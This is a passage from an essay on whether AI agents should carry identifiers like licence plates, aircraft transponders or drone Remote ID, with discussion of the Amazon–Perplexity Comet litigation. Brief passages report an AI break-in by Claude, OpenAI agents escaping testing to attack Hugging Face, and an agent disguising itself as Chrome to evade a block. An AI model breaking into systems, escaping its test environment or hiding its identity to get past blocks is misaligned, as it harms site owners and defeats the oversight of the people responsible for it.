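For most of the last century, a look-up began when somebody noticed a particular car. Automatic plate readers photograph every plate that passes. By connecting many readers, police can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks (Seets, *What We Know*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, told the Washington Post that it has more than 120,000 cameras, which record about 20 billion scans a month. Young Americans for Liberty repeats these figures on its campaign site about the cameras. A volunteer map had located 133,607 plate readers of all brands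 by August 2026, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026).

The 1994 Act does little about this, because it protects the link between a number and a name, and a police officer who wants to follow his ex-wife already knows her number. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that an officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, used the cameras more than 40 times to track a former partner. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many of them to follow partners or relatives.

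Authorised searches can be just as contentious. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes the case and discusses whether police need a warrant for such searches.

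American courts have mostly held that they don't. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), two drivers challenged a network of 176 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. In four and a half months, the cameras had photographed one driver's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times, although the police had never searched for either car outside the lawsuit. The federal district court ruled for the city because the network left too many gaps to record the whole of a person's movements, but it accepted that a denser network might be unconstitutional some day.

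In *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, Parsi (2026) objects that the harm comes from keeping a searchable record, even if no one has searched it. People may change where they go because they know the record exists, and a hacker could steal it. The two drivers have appealed, and their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) in April.

A later case went the other way. A sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, searched Flock's database for a car driven by Melisa Kyle and found more than fifty sightings from the previous month, across several states. He cited "traffic violation" and "investigation", but Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) says he had no grounds for suspicion except her California plate. He later found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car. On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence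 because the deputy had searched without a warrant.

*Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) attributes much of Hill's reasoning to *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June. The Court held that police obtaining a few hours of phone location data from a technology company was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches under the US Constitution (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

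It seems premature to conclude from recent cases that plate readers are unconstitutional, as Tokson (2026) does in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*. A California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras the day after Hill ruled, and in November a federal judge in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. The Fifth Circuit had also sided with the police in *Porter*, though it ruled before *Chatrie* and the case involved a town with about ten cameras.

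Flock is cutting the standard period for keeping data from 30 days to seven, and from January officers must enter a case number before they search. Robert Frommer, a lawyer for the Norfolk drivers, called the changes "window dressing" because officers would still decide for themselves when to search. But search logs do help catch some abuse. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after Flock's audit function showed that they had misused the system.

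Deleting data after a week probably does little to hinder police investigations. Flock says that about 90% of searches already happen within a week of the sighting, according to the ACLU of Maine. Deleting records of AI agents that quickly could hinder investigations much more, since Anthropic took until August to find a break-in that Claude had carried out in January. A sensible rule might let websites keep records of visiting agents only briefly, while providers keep their own logs for longer.

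### Who would be in the register?

A vehicle register can list a car's owner even when someone else drives. A register of AI agents could list the user, the provider or a third firm that operates the agent. An agent like ChatGPT's is comparable to a hired car. The car's plate leads to the rental company, and the company's contract leads to the driver. Similarly, an agent's identifier could lead to the provider, and the provider's records to the user.

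This doesn't work for a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent at home, because there is no rental company. The hobbyist would have to register personally, much as Estonia's draft plan proposed.

### Does the number follow the machine or the driver?

When someone sells a car, the ordinary plates usually stay on it in California, while in New York the seller keeps them. Either rule works because a car lasts for years and can only be in one place at a time. An agent may last a few seconds or run as a thousand copies, and its operator can switch the model in the middle of a job, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If each copy had its own number, most of the numbers would soon belong to copies that no longer exist.

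The operator could instead give all of a user's agents one lasting number. That number would be easier to trace but would expose far more than a plate does. A driver who doesn't want a camera to record a visit to a clinic can take the bus. But if someone's agent shows the same number to a clinic, a bank and a newspaper, they can compare records and learn that one person uses all three. If the bank knows that person's name, the others could learn it too.

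The Norfolk court's reasoning also suggests that a public number is riskier for agents than for cars. Norfolk has more than 1,700 miles of road, and its police had cameras in only 75 clusters, so most journeys went largely unrecorded. On the web, every site an agent visits can record its number. Websites don't automatically pool their records, but a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of them, could see a large share of an agent's visits without asking anyone. A number that changes from site to site would prevent much of this tracking, though the provider would still need to be able to trace each one.

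### How easy is it to copy?

Criminals sometimes copy a plate from a similar car, and the innocent owner gets the fines. Police can check whether the plate matches the make and colour of the car, and they know something is wrong if one plate appears in two distant cities at the same time. These checks wouldn't help much with agents, because an agent has no physical appearance to compare and its copies may legitimately run in two places at once. Anyone can also copy a number sent as plain text, just as they can copy a user-agent string.

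Agents could still have identifiers that are harder to forge than license plates. A cryptographic signature like the one on ChatGPT's requests depends on a secret key, so someone who sees the signature can't use it to sign new requests.

A missing identifier is a bigger problem for AI agents than for cars because it can be harder to notice. Any police officer can recognize a car and see that it has no plate. But an agent in the user's own browser can look like a human visitor, so the website's operator may not realize that an identifier is missing.

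### What would count as a bicycle?

Whether a traveller needs a number plate depends roughly on how much damage their vehicle can do, and having a motor isn't enough to require one. Pedestrians don't need plates, and in most places neither do cyclists, though Japan requires owners to register bicycles, mainly to deter theft. France's first national rule on number plates, in 1901, applied only to cars that could go faster than 30 kilometres an hour. EU law treats an electric bicycle as an ordinary bicycle if its motor has no more than 250 watts, only assists pedalling, and cuts out at 25 kilometres an hour. Faster models generally count as mopeds and need a plate.

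Vehicle registration is a limited precedent for giving AI agents transparency duties that people don't have. People need a registration number to drive to a shop but not to walk there, because a car endangers other people in a way that walking doesn't. This supports a duty only for agents that can do more harm than a person acting alone.

An agent that compares fares for one user, at roughly the speed of a person, is more like a bicycle. HUMAN Security found that agents mostly browse and rarely buy, so most would probably fall into this group. An agent that can move large sums, phone thousands of strangers or run code on other people's computers is more like a lorry. The number of agents also matters, because a thousand individually harmless agents that keep reloading the same page can bring down a small website.

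AI agents are harder to classify than electric bicycles because an agent can change categories within an hour. An electric bicycle's limits are built into its motor, so an inspector can test them, but the same agent might read the news at nine and transfer someone's savings at ten. Regulators could classify agents by their permissions, such as how much they may spend, how many messages they may send and whether they may start sub-agents. A limit that a bank enforces, such as $50 on a payment card, is a better basis for an exemption than an instruction to the agent to be careful.

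A car that never leaves a private test track usually needs no plate. But AI agents can escape from testing, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A register meant to cover such incidents would have to include powerful agents while they are still being tested.

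## Aircraft transponders and drone Remote ID: broadcasting identity and position

Number plates work only at close range. Nobody on the ground can read the registration on an airliner at 35,000 feet, so aircraft transmit their identity by radio. Most drones in the United States have had to do the same since September 2023. These transmissions also give the aircraft's position, and a drone's transmission usually gives the position of the person flying it too.

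### What an aircraft transmits, and why

Aircraft use ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) to broadcast their position, which onboard equipment usually works out from GPS. The eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, part of the US federal regulations, lists 19 items that the broadcast must contain. They include the aircraft's latitude and longitude, altitude, velocity and size, its call sign, any emergency the crew has reported, and a 24-bit address assigned to that aircraft.

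An aircraft in the air must send its position and velocity at least once a second, and each position must be no more than two seconds old. When it is stationary at an airport, every five seconds is enough. The signal isn't encrypted, because strangers need to read it. Controllers use it, and so can other aircraft and anyone on the ground with a cheap receiver.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, published the requirement in May 2010 and gave owners almost ten years to fit the equipment. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rule has applied in designated airspace since January 2020. That airspace includes airliners' cruising altitudes and the areas around busy airports.

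The main purpose was to keep aircraft apart. A radar antenna has to turn, so controllers get a new position for each aircraft only every five to twelve seconds. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 500 miles an hour, get more than a quarter of a mile closer every second.

Pilots don't need to know each other's names to avoid a collision, and the regulation partly allows for this. Some transmitters that the FAA permits only at lower altitudes can generate a temporary address, which a pilot may use if they haven't filed a flight plan or asked for air traffic control services. A temporary address works as well as a permanent one for helping other pilots see and avoid the aircraft, as long as no other aircraft nearby is using the same address.

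### How the public began tracking private jets

The permanent address an aircraft broadcasts is a pseudonym, like a plate number, but for years anyone could use the FAA's public aircraft registry to link it to a name. The FAA's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2019) describes how amateur plane spotters captured the broadcasts, matched them to the registry, and shared the results on websites such as ADS-B Exchange.

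In 2020 Jack Sweeney, a student in Florida, set up a Twitter account that automatically posted the movements of Elon Musk's private jet. Musk offered him $5,000 to take it down. In December 2022, less than two months after Musk bought Twitter, the company suspended the account, and Musk called its posts "assassination coordinates".

The same kind of data has exposed things the public had good reason to know. In 2016 BuzzFeed News used flight-tracking records to map surveillance flights by FBI and Homeland Security planes over American cities. The data also helps airports bill pilots, who were required to install the equipment to avoid collisions. AOPA, which represents private pilots, complains that many airports have introduced landing fees that outside companies collect automatically.

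A public identifier for AI agents could easily end up serving other purposes in the same way. A shop might ask for one to stop an agent from overloading its site, then use it to recognise a customer who always pays full price.

### Hiding an aircraft that still has to transmit

Owners can ask for three kinds of relief, and each acts on a different part of the chain between the signal and the name.

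The oldest is Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD). The FAA supplies flight data to tracking websites, which must agree to hide any aircraft on the LADD list. But the aircraft keeps transmitting, and FLYING's *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* points out that people who collect the signals with their own receivers, such as a network of hobbyists, have no duty to hide anything.

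A second programme changes the signal by letting an owner broadcast a temporary 24-bit address, known as a Privacy ICAO Address, that the public registry doesn't link to them. According to the FAA's *ADS-B Privacy*, the owner applies, waits up to ten business days, reprograms the transmitter, and flies the aircraft to prove that it is sending the new address correctly. The aircraft also needs a call sign from an outside company. The FAA still knows whose aircraft it is and can tell the police or the military.

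The owner can ask for another address after 20 days. AIN's *FAA Updates ADS-B Privacy ICAO Address Program* (2024) reports that the FAA set this interval in an update that also exempted the records from freedom-of-information requests. The temporary address doesn't hide where the aircraft goes, though, and its route is often enough to identify it. For example, a jet with an unknown address might leave the airport where a well-known executive keeps his plane and land in the city where he gives a speech that evening. A spotter who makes the connection could identify him on every flight that used the address, perhaps for weeks before and after. If the address changed after every flight, the spotter could identify him only on that flight.

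Few owners use the programme, and FLYING notes that its temporary addresses can be told apart from ordinary ones, so a jet that has one stands out. The programme also covers only US-managed airspace. A jet that arrives in New York under a temporary address must leave for London under its permanent one, so someone watching the airport can match the two.

The third kind of relief is the right of private owners to have the FAA withhold their personal details from public view. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 created this right, and the FAA began taking requests online in March 2025. This should work fairly well for someone who buys a plane now, but it does less for an owner whose name appears in old copies of the registry, which the FAA can't recall. AOPA acknowledges that buyers need to check who owns a plane, and suggests letting owners grant one-time or temporary access to their details.

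*Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)*, from the business aviation trade body NBAA, advises owners who want the most privacy to combine LADD with a temporary address. Together, these measures mostly stop casual observers, but someone with a receiver, patience and a photograph of the plane can probably still follow it.

### Government aircraft that don't transmit

The government also made exceptions for itself. According to ATW, an airline trade magazine, Congress stopped the Transportation Department from enforcing the ADS-B rule against fighters, bombers and special-mission aircraft. The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) let federal, state and local agencies switch off their transmitters during sensitive operations, such as those for national defence.

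On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter wasn't transmitting ADS-B Out. Little Apple Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the Army kept it off for security reasons, although this was a training flight.

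The evidence doesn't clearly show that the missing broadcast caused the crash. The helicopter had a transponder that responded to radar, and AIN's *NTSB Hearing* (2025) reports that the ADS-B problems didn't hamper the controllers. Jennifer Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) explains that an older collision-warning system also alerted the jet's crew about 19 seconds before impact. But their airline had told pilots not to manoeuvre on such an alert alone, and the crew were busy landing at night. They seem to have seen the helicopter only about one second before the collision.

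Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. She has said that the pilots would have avoided the collision if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In, which shows a crew where nearby aircraft are. The rule in force required aircraft to transmit ADS-B signals but not to receive them.

Investigators also found that the helicopter couldn't have transmitted ADS-B Out even if the crew had tried. The Army had installed the transponder in April 2023, probably with at least one wrong setting, and the helicopter had produced no ADS-B data since. A broken solder connection also made the transponder send the wrong 24-bit address. The Army didn't catch the wrong settings when it checked the transponder after installation, and it had no routine for checking again. Other helicopters in the same battalion had a wrong setting too.

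An AI agent's identifier could fail unnoticed in the same way. A software change might stop the signature from reaching the websites a provider's agents visit, and the provider would see nothing wrong. The NTSB recommended that the Army check at least once a year what its transponders actually send. A provider could easily check every hour by sending its agents to a test page and reading what arrives. The helicopter's fault may have lasted so long partly because the exemption made missing broadcasts normal. If every agent had to carry an identifier, a missing one would at least be suspicious.

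Congress has argued about the military's exemption for much of the time since then. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a rival bill in April 2026. Negotiators announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026. Amelia Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that aircraft already required to carry ADS-B Out would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The agreement isn't law yet, and the lead negotiators expect both chambers to vote on it as part of a larger year-end package.

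The bill would narrow the exemption for special missions. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. The FAA would have to review the exceptions every year, and auditors would compare how often agencies used them before and after the change.

Any transparency duty for AI agents would attract similar requests for exemptions. A police force that sends an agent to investigate a fraudulent shop won't want the agent to identify itself. That seems a fair reason for an exemption, but the Army used its exemption for a training flight, which shows why someone outside the agency should count how often the agency uses one.

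### What a drone transmits

The rule for drones, called Remote ID, has a different purpose. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) mentions safety in the air, but much of its reasoning is about finding the people responsible. Two of the problems it cites have counterparts in AI agents. The person flying a drone isn't on board, which makes it hard to connect the aircraft to its operator, and the drone's registration number is too small to read in flight.

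A drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast the following from take-off to shutdown:

- a unique identifier, which is either the drone's serial number or a session ID
- the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, meaning the device that the pilot is holding or sitting at
- the time
- whether there is an emergency, such as a low battery

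Broadcasting a session ID instead of a serial number gives the operator more privacy, because a neighbour can't recognise the same drone next week by its number. It doesn't hide the control station's location. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, but the eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* requires the module to send its own serial number rather than a session ID. The module sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, which helps a pilot who walks away after launch.

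If the broadcast fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable, under the eCFR's *Operating Requirement*. Drones without Remote ID equipment can fly only at FAA-approved sites, where the pilot must stay inside the boundary and keep the drone in sight. Clubs, schools and universities can apply for such a site. The rule doesn't apply indoors or inside a netted enclosure.

Rupprecht Law's *Remote Identification*, by a lawyer who represented opponents of the rule, explains that a drone weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less has to broadcast only if it also has to be registered. Someone who flies such a drone for fun is exempt, but if she flies it commercially, she has to register it and broadcast. The exemption therefore depends on the activity as well as the drone's weight, and a rule for AI agents could work the same way. An agent that helps someone choose a novel might need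 no identifier until it starts buying stock for her bookshop.

The FAA mostly prohibits drones from using ADS-B because it worried that the extra transmitters would saturate the frequencies and could leave ground receivers unable to pick up signals. An identification system that works for thousands of aircraft may fail for a million drones, and the number of AI agents can grow much faster than the number of drones.

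### The internet plan that the FAA dropped

The FAA's 2019 proposal would also have required drones to report their identity and position over the internet during flight, to a private company that would pass the information on where appropriate. The proposal drew about 53,000 comments, many from people who fly for recreation. The FAA says it met public opposition and unforeseen technical problems, and it removed the requirement from the final rule. One difficulty was that people fly drones in places without internet access.

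Dropping the plan also made the rule cheaper. The FAA estimated the proposal's net cost at $582 million over ten years, and the final rule's at $227 million.

The switch to local broadcast mattered more for privacy than the list of fields. A local broadcast reaches only people nearby, and the information disappears unless one of them records it. Under the internet plan, a few companies would have routinely received data on flights across the whole country. The same choice arises for agents. If an agent shows its identifier only to the websites it visits, each website's operator learns only about visits to that site, but if the agent has to check in with a central service before every visit, the service's operator learns about all of them.

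### The privacy case

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot, and RaceDayQuads, the drone shop he owns, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the Remote ID rule, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. Writing for a unanimous court in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), also known as *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*, Judge Cornelia Pillard rejected that argument. She reasoned that people almost always fly drones in public, so requiring a drone to broadcast its location and its operator's while it is in the air "violates no reasonable expectation of privacy".

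Her opinion relied on several limits in the rule. The broadcast is local and lasts only as long as the flight. It includes no name, and the FAA can match it to the owner's details only when necessary for enforcement. The FAA also had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts. Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional* quotes her as calling this a "far cry" from continuous surveillance.

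Brennan also worried that the police could use the broadcasts to follow a pilot for weeks, or to identify someone flying from home. Pillard didn't decide whether that would be constitutional, because Brennan hadn't shown that it had happened to him or was about to.

Some of the limits she relied on aren't very secure. The rule doesn't stop a private company from setting up receivers across a city and storing everything they pick up. In June 2025 an executive order directed the FAA to give federal, state and local agencies automatic, real-time access to the personal details behind Remote ID signals, as far as the law allows. If an officer can see a name as soon as a drone takes off, the records are no longer difficult for police to get, though they are still closed to the public. A challenge to stored records might also do better after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*.

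### Do pilots comply, and do the police use it?

The FAA put off enforcement of Remote ID by six months, to March 2024, because pilots couldn't get enough broadcast modules. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that police forces often knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was developing a way for them to look up a drone's owner but had no plan or timetable for releasing it, so in the first months of full enforcement an officer who picked up a drone's serial number could not easily find out who owned it.

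The public doesn't seem to have used it much either. In November and December 2024, people in New Jersey reported swarms of mysterious drones. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 led to further investigation. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen legal drones, ordinary planes and helicopters, and stars. Many of the drones and planes were presumably transmitting, and a phone app might have identified some of them in seconds, but broadcasting an identifier doesn't reassure people who never look it up.

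Compliance is harder to judge. Owners had registered 865,505 drones with the FAA by mid-2022, but registration doesn't show whether a drone transmits. Counting broadcasts misses the drones that don't. Someone has to detect those another way, such as by radar or camera, and notice that no broadcast matches. Estimates of agent traffic likewise miss agents that don't identify themselves.

Because of these gaps, Remote ID is weak evidence that a similar duty would make AI agents accountable. It shows that a government can write such a rule, get manufacturers to build the broadcast into their drones, and defend the rule in court, but not yet that the rule catches many reckless pilots. A pilot who plans a crime can fly a home-built drone that transmits nothing.

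### The European version

Since January 2024, the European Union has required most new drones to broadcast their identity and position. As in the United States, the broadcast includes the pilot's position, but European drones also send their operator's registration number, which is the same on every drone the operator owns. A photographer's three drones could broadcast three different serial numbers in the United States, while in Europe anyone nearby with a receiver can tell that all three belong to the same person, though they can't look up her name.

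Europe also kept a form of the internet reporting that the FAA dropped. It applies only in U-space, zones for heavy drone traffic where services need information about every drone to keep drones apart.

| | Aircraft with ADS-B Out | US drone with built-in Remote ID | EU drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The aircraft's permanent address, or sometimes a temporary one | The drone's serial number, or a session ID | The drone's serial number and the operator's registration number |
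| Position of the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position of a person on the ground | No | Control station | Pilot, or the take-off point if the pilot's position is unavailable |
| Who can look up the owner's name | Anyone, unless the owner has asked the FAA to withhold it | The FAA, and police through it | The authorities |

### A machine that exposes a person

Remote ID is the clearest existing example of a transparency rule that is stricter for machines than for people. Someone can fly a small plane across rural Kansas, far from any busy airport, without transmitting ADS-B. If she lands in a field and flies a one-pound drone for fun, the drone has to broadcast her position, even though the crewed plane could do far more damage.

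The law makes this difference because a drone's pilot is not on board, not because drones are more dangerous. A plane's pilot will be hurt if it crashes, and she has to land somewhere, so people who want to know who was flying can usually wait for her. A drone's pilot risks little more than the price of the drone and can leave while it is still in the air. Broadcasting the control station's position gives the police another way to find the pilot.

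Much of this reasoning applies to AI agents, whose users are just as far from any harm their agents cause. So far, Remote ID supports giving agents duties that people don't have.

But it also shows how a duty on a machine can expose its user. Remote ID keeps the pilot's name in a protected file but broadcasts her location to anyone within range. On Helen Nissenbaum's account of anonymity, withholding the name protects very little, because a stranger with the pilot's coordinates can reach her without it. That stranger might be a police officer, but also a thief who wants the drone or a neighbour furious about it.

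In a war, broadcasting a drone pilot's position can get the pilot killed. Drones from DJI, the largest manufacturer, broadcast their pilots' positions before Remote ID, and DJI sold receivers that could read the signals. In 2022 Ukrainian officials accused Russian forces of using these receivers to find and attack Ukrainian drone pilots. DJI had described the signals as encrypted but later admitted that they weren't.

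For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a drone control station's position is the user's home IP address. Websites already get that address when the agent runs in the user's own browser, but not when it runs in a data centre. A rule modelled on the drone rule would make cloud agents disclose where their users are, which would be a bad idea. The court accepted Remote ID because pilots fly in public, but people mostly use agents at home, to read, shop and ask about things they may not have told anyone. This is close to the situation Pillard left undecided.

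Website owners also don't need the user's location. A police officer wants to know where a drone pilot is so that she can walk over and make him land, but stopping an agent doesn't require going to its user. In the matplotlib case, someone only had to switch it off. An agent could carry an address where people can report a problem and get a prompt response. If the provider answered the reports, the user's name and location could stay private. A hobbyist who runs the whole system at home would have to answer them personally, but a pseudonymous email address would be enough.

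A drone has to land when its Remote ID signal fails, and a similar duty could also apply to AI agents. An agent that loses its identifier halfway through a job could finish its current step and pause. Pausing immediately might leave a customer with a flight booked but no hotel, so the rule would need some equivalent of "as soon as practicable".

### Does software have a shared airspace?

ADS-B exists because any two aircraft might collide. Most of the web doesn't have this problem, since a thousand agents can read the same page at once without colliding. If they slow the website down, its owner can limit how often each visitor loads a page without knowing who the visitors are. An agent comparing fares for one user has no more reason to broadcast its presence to other agents than a reader in a library has to announce herself to other readers.

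Collisions do happen when agents change something that others are using. Two coding agents that edit the same file, for example, can overwrite each other's work. To take turns, each needs to know that another agent is editing the file, and perhaps which one, but not who the other's user is. The same is true of the pilot with the made-up address, since others need to know where she is and her name doesn't help them.

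Financial markets are more like an airspace. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered, as automated trading programs reacted to a large sale and to each other. Traders who had nothing to do with the sale lost money, just as airline passengers can die because of another aircraft. Exchanges publish prices and trades without the traders' names, but regulators can find out who traded. AI agents could follow the same arrangement.

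The telephone network and public consultations are shared too, but what matters there is which calls or comments come from the same operator.

US airspace also has a single authority, the federal government, which can impose one rule on everyone who uses it, partly because people on the ground can't protect themselves from a falling drone. A website, by contrast, has an owner who can require visitors to log in and turn away those who don't. An airline may therefore be able to require agents to identify themselves on its site without any new law. Whether it should be free to treat a customer's agent differently from the customer depends on whether the agent counts as a separate visitor.

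## Is a user's agent a separate party or the user's own tool?

Some people think a user's AI agent is simply a better tool. An airline doesn't care whether a customer types her travel dates or dictates them to her phone, and they think it shouldn't care whether she uses an agent either. The agent does what she asks, often through her own account, so she is still the customer. On this view, she owes the airline no more than she did before, and a rule that makes her agent announce itself penalises her for using good software.

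Perplexity has defended roughly this position against Amazon since 2025. A federal appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but on a ground that settles almost nothing about disclosure.

### What Amazon demanded

The dispute began before Comet existed. According to Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders in 2024 through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. This made it hard for customers to return things. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to stop.

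In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Perplexity's agent, Comet, was shopping in users' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet. By Amazon's account, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that evaded the block.

Amazon wanted Perplexity to stop presenting Comet as Chrome, to identify the agent openly, and to respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store. The last demand explains most of the resistance to the first two. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the user-agent string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon both identify the assistant and block it.

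Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's summary in *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. On this view, if a customer may look at her order history, she may also have software look at it for her.

Amazon compared Comet to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work openly with restaurants and airlines. The comparison fits Buy with Pro much better than Comet. A delivery app takes the order and the money, and the restaurant deals with the app. But when someone buys a kettle through Comet, Amazon charges her card, sends the kettle to her door and knows who she is.

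The practice Amazon describes is also less settled than it sounds. Intermediaries often need consent, but usually because a contract or statute requires it. Delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking them, until California and other states passed laws requiring the restaurant's agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites lawsuits in which Southwest and Ryanair used anti-hacking law against companies that collected or resold their fares.

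### Who "accesses" a website?

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

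On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. She thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity, even if its customers had. The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

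At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, didn't adopt that analogy, and it vacated the injunction on 4 August. The judges held that accessing a computer means entering the computer system itself, and that the user does this because her browser contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers don't. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the ruling's central sentence, that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

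All software is a tool in the court's sense, so the ruling doesn't fully establish that an agent is just the user with a better tool. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't legal persons either, and nobody would conclude from this that they were free to hide who they belonged to.

The judges also didn't endorse the idea that an agent inherits its user's permissions. They never had to decide whether a customer can authorise something Amazon has forbidden, because they found that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, is a difficult precedent for Perplexity on this point. Power Ventures, whose website combined people's social-media accounts, sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. The judges in August distinguished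 that case mainly because Power Ventures' own systems had caused the messages to be sent on Facebook directly.

The result therefore depends heavily on which computer contacts the website. When ChatGPT shops through its cloud browser, the requests come from a data centre, and Cooley notes that direct contact between a provider's servers and a website could still make the provider liable, as could greater control over the agent. This distinction is a poor guide to who should disclose what, though it may make sense in a law against computer break-ins. The user has given the same instruction in both cases and may not know which browser ChatGPT chose.

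The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open claims based on contract or on civil wrongs such as trespass. They ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, given the evidence so far.

The judges were cautious partly because the CFAA is a criminal statute, so under Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by shopping with an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

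Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the main fact behind the August decision would be wrong.

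### If the agent is the user, so is the breach

In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still control access through the terms of service its customers accept. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks what this means for those customers. If the user accessed Amazon and Perplexity didn't, the user may have broken the rules.

On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to, which require agents to identify themselves.

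A customer who argues that her agent's actions are simply her own can hardly deny responsibility for them. The argument frees her from any special duty as an agent's owner, but it also makes her liable if the agent breaks a contract she agreed to. Courts can enforce terms of service as well. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled on the anti-hacking question in favor of hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and according to Ropes & Gray the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

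Still, almost nobody reads these agreements, so they are weak evidence that customers accepted a disclosure duty. Goldman worries that people will incur serious liability by accident under so many private rules. A contract also binds only those who made it. Most of Amazon's product pages are open to anyone, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that the company's own privacy notice suggests signing out before browsing to protect privacy.

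### What happens to agents that give their names

A website can list the programs it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. In November 2025, Amazon added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, to its list (Modern Retail, 2025). The file isn't legally binding (eMarketer, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*), so it stops only programs that identify themselves and follow it. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use against Muse because Muse gave no name that Amazon could list.

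Agents that identified themselves were therefore easier to exclude than agents that didn't. Those that didn't avoided exclusion only for a while, though, since Amazon detected both Comet and Muse.

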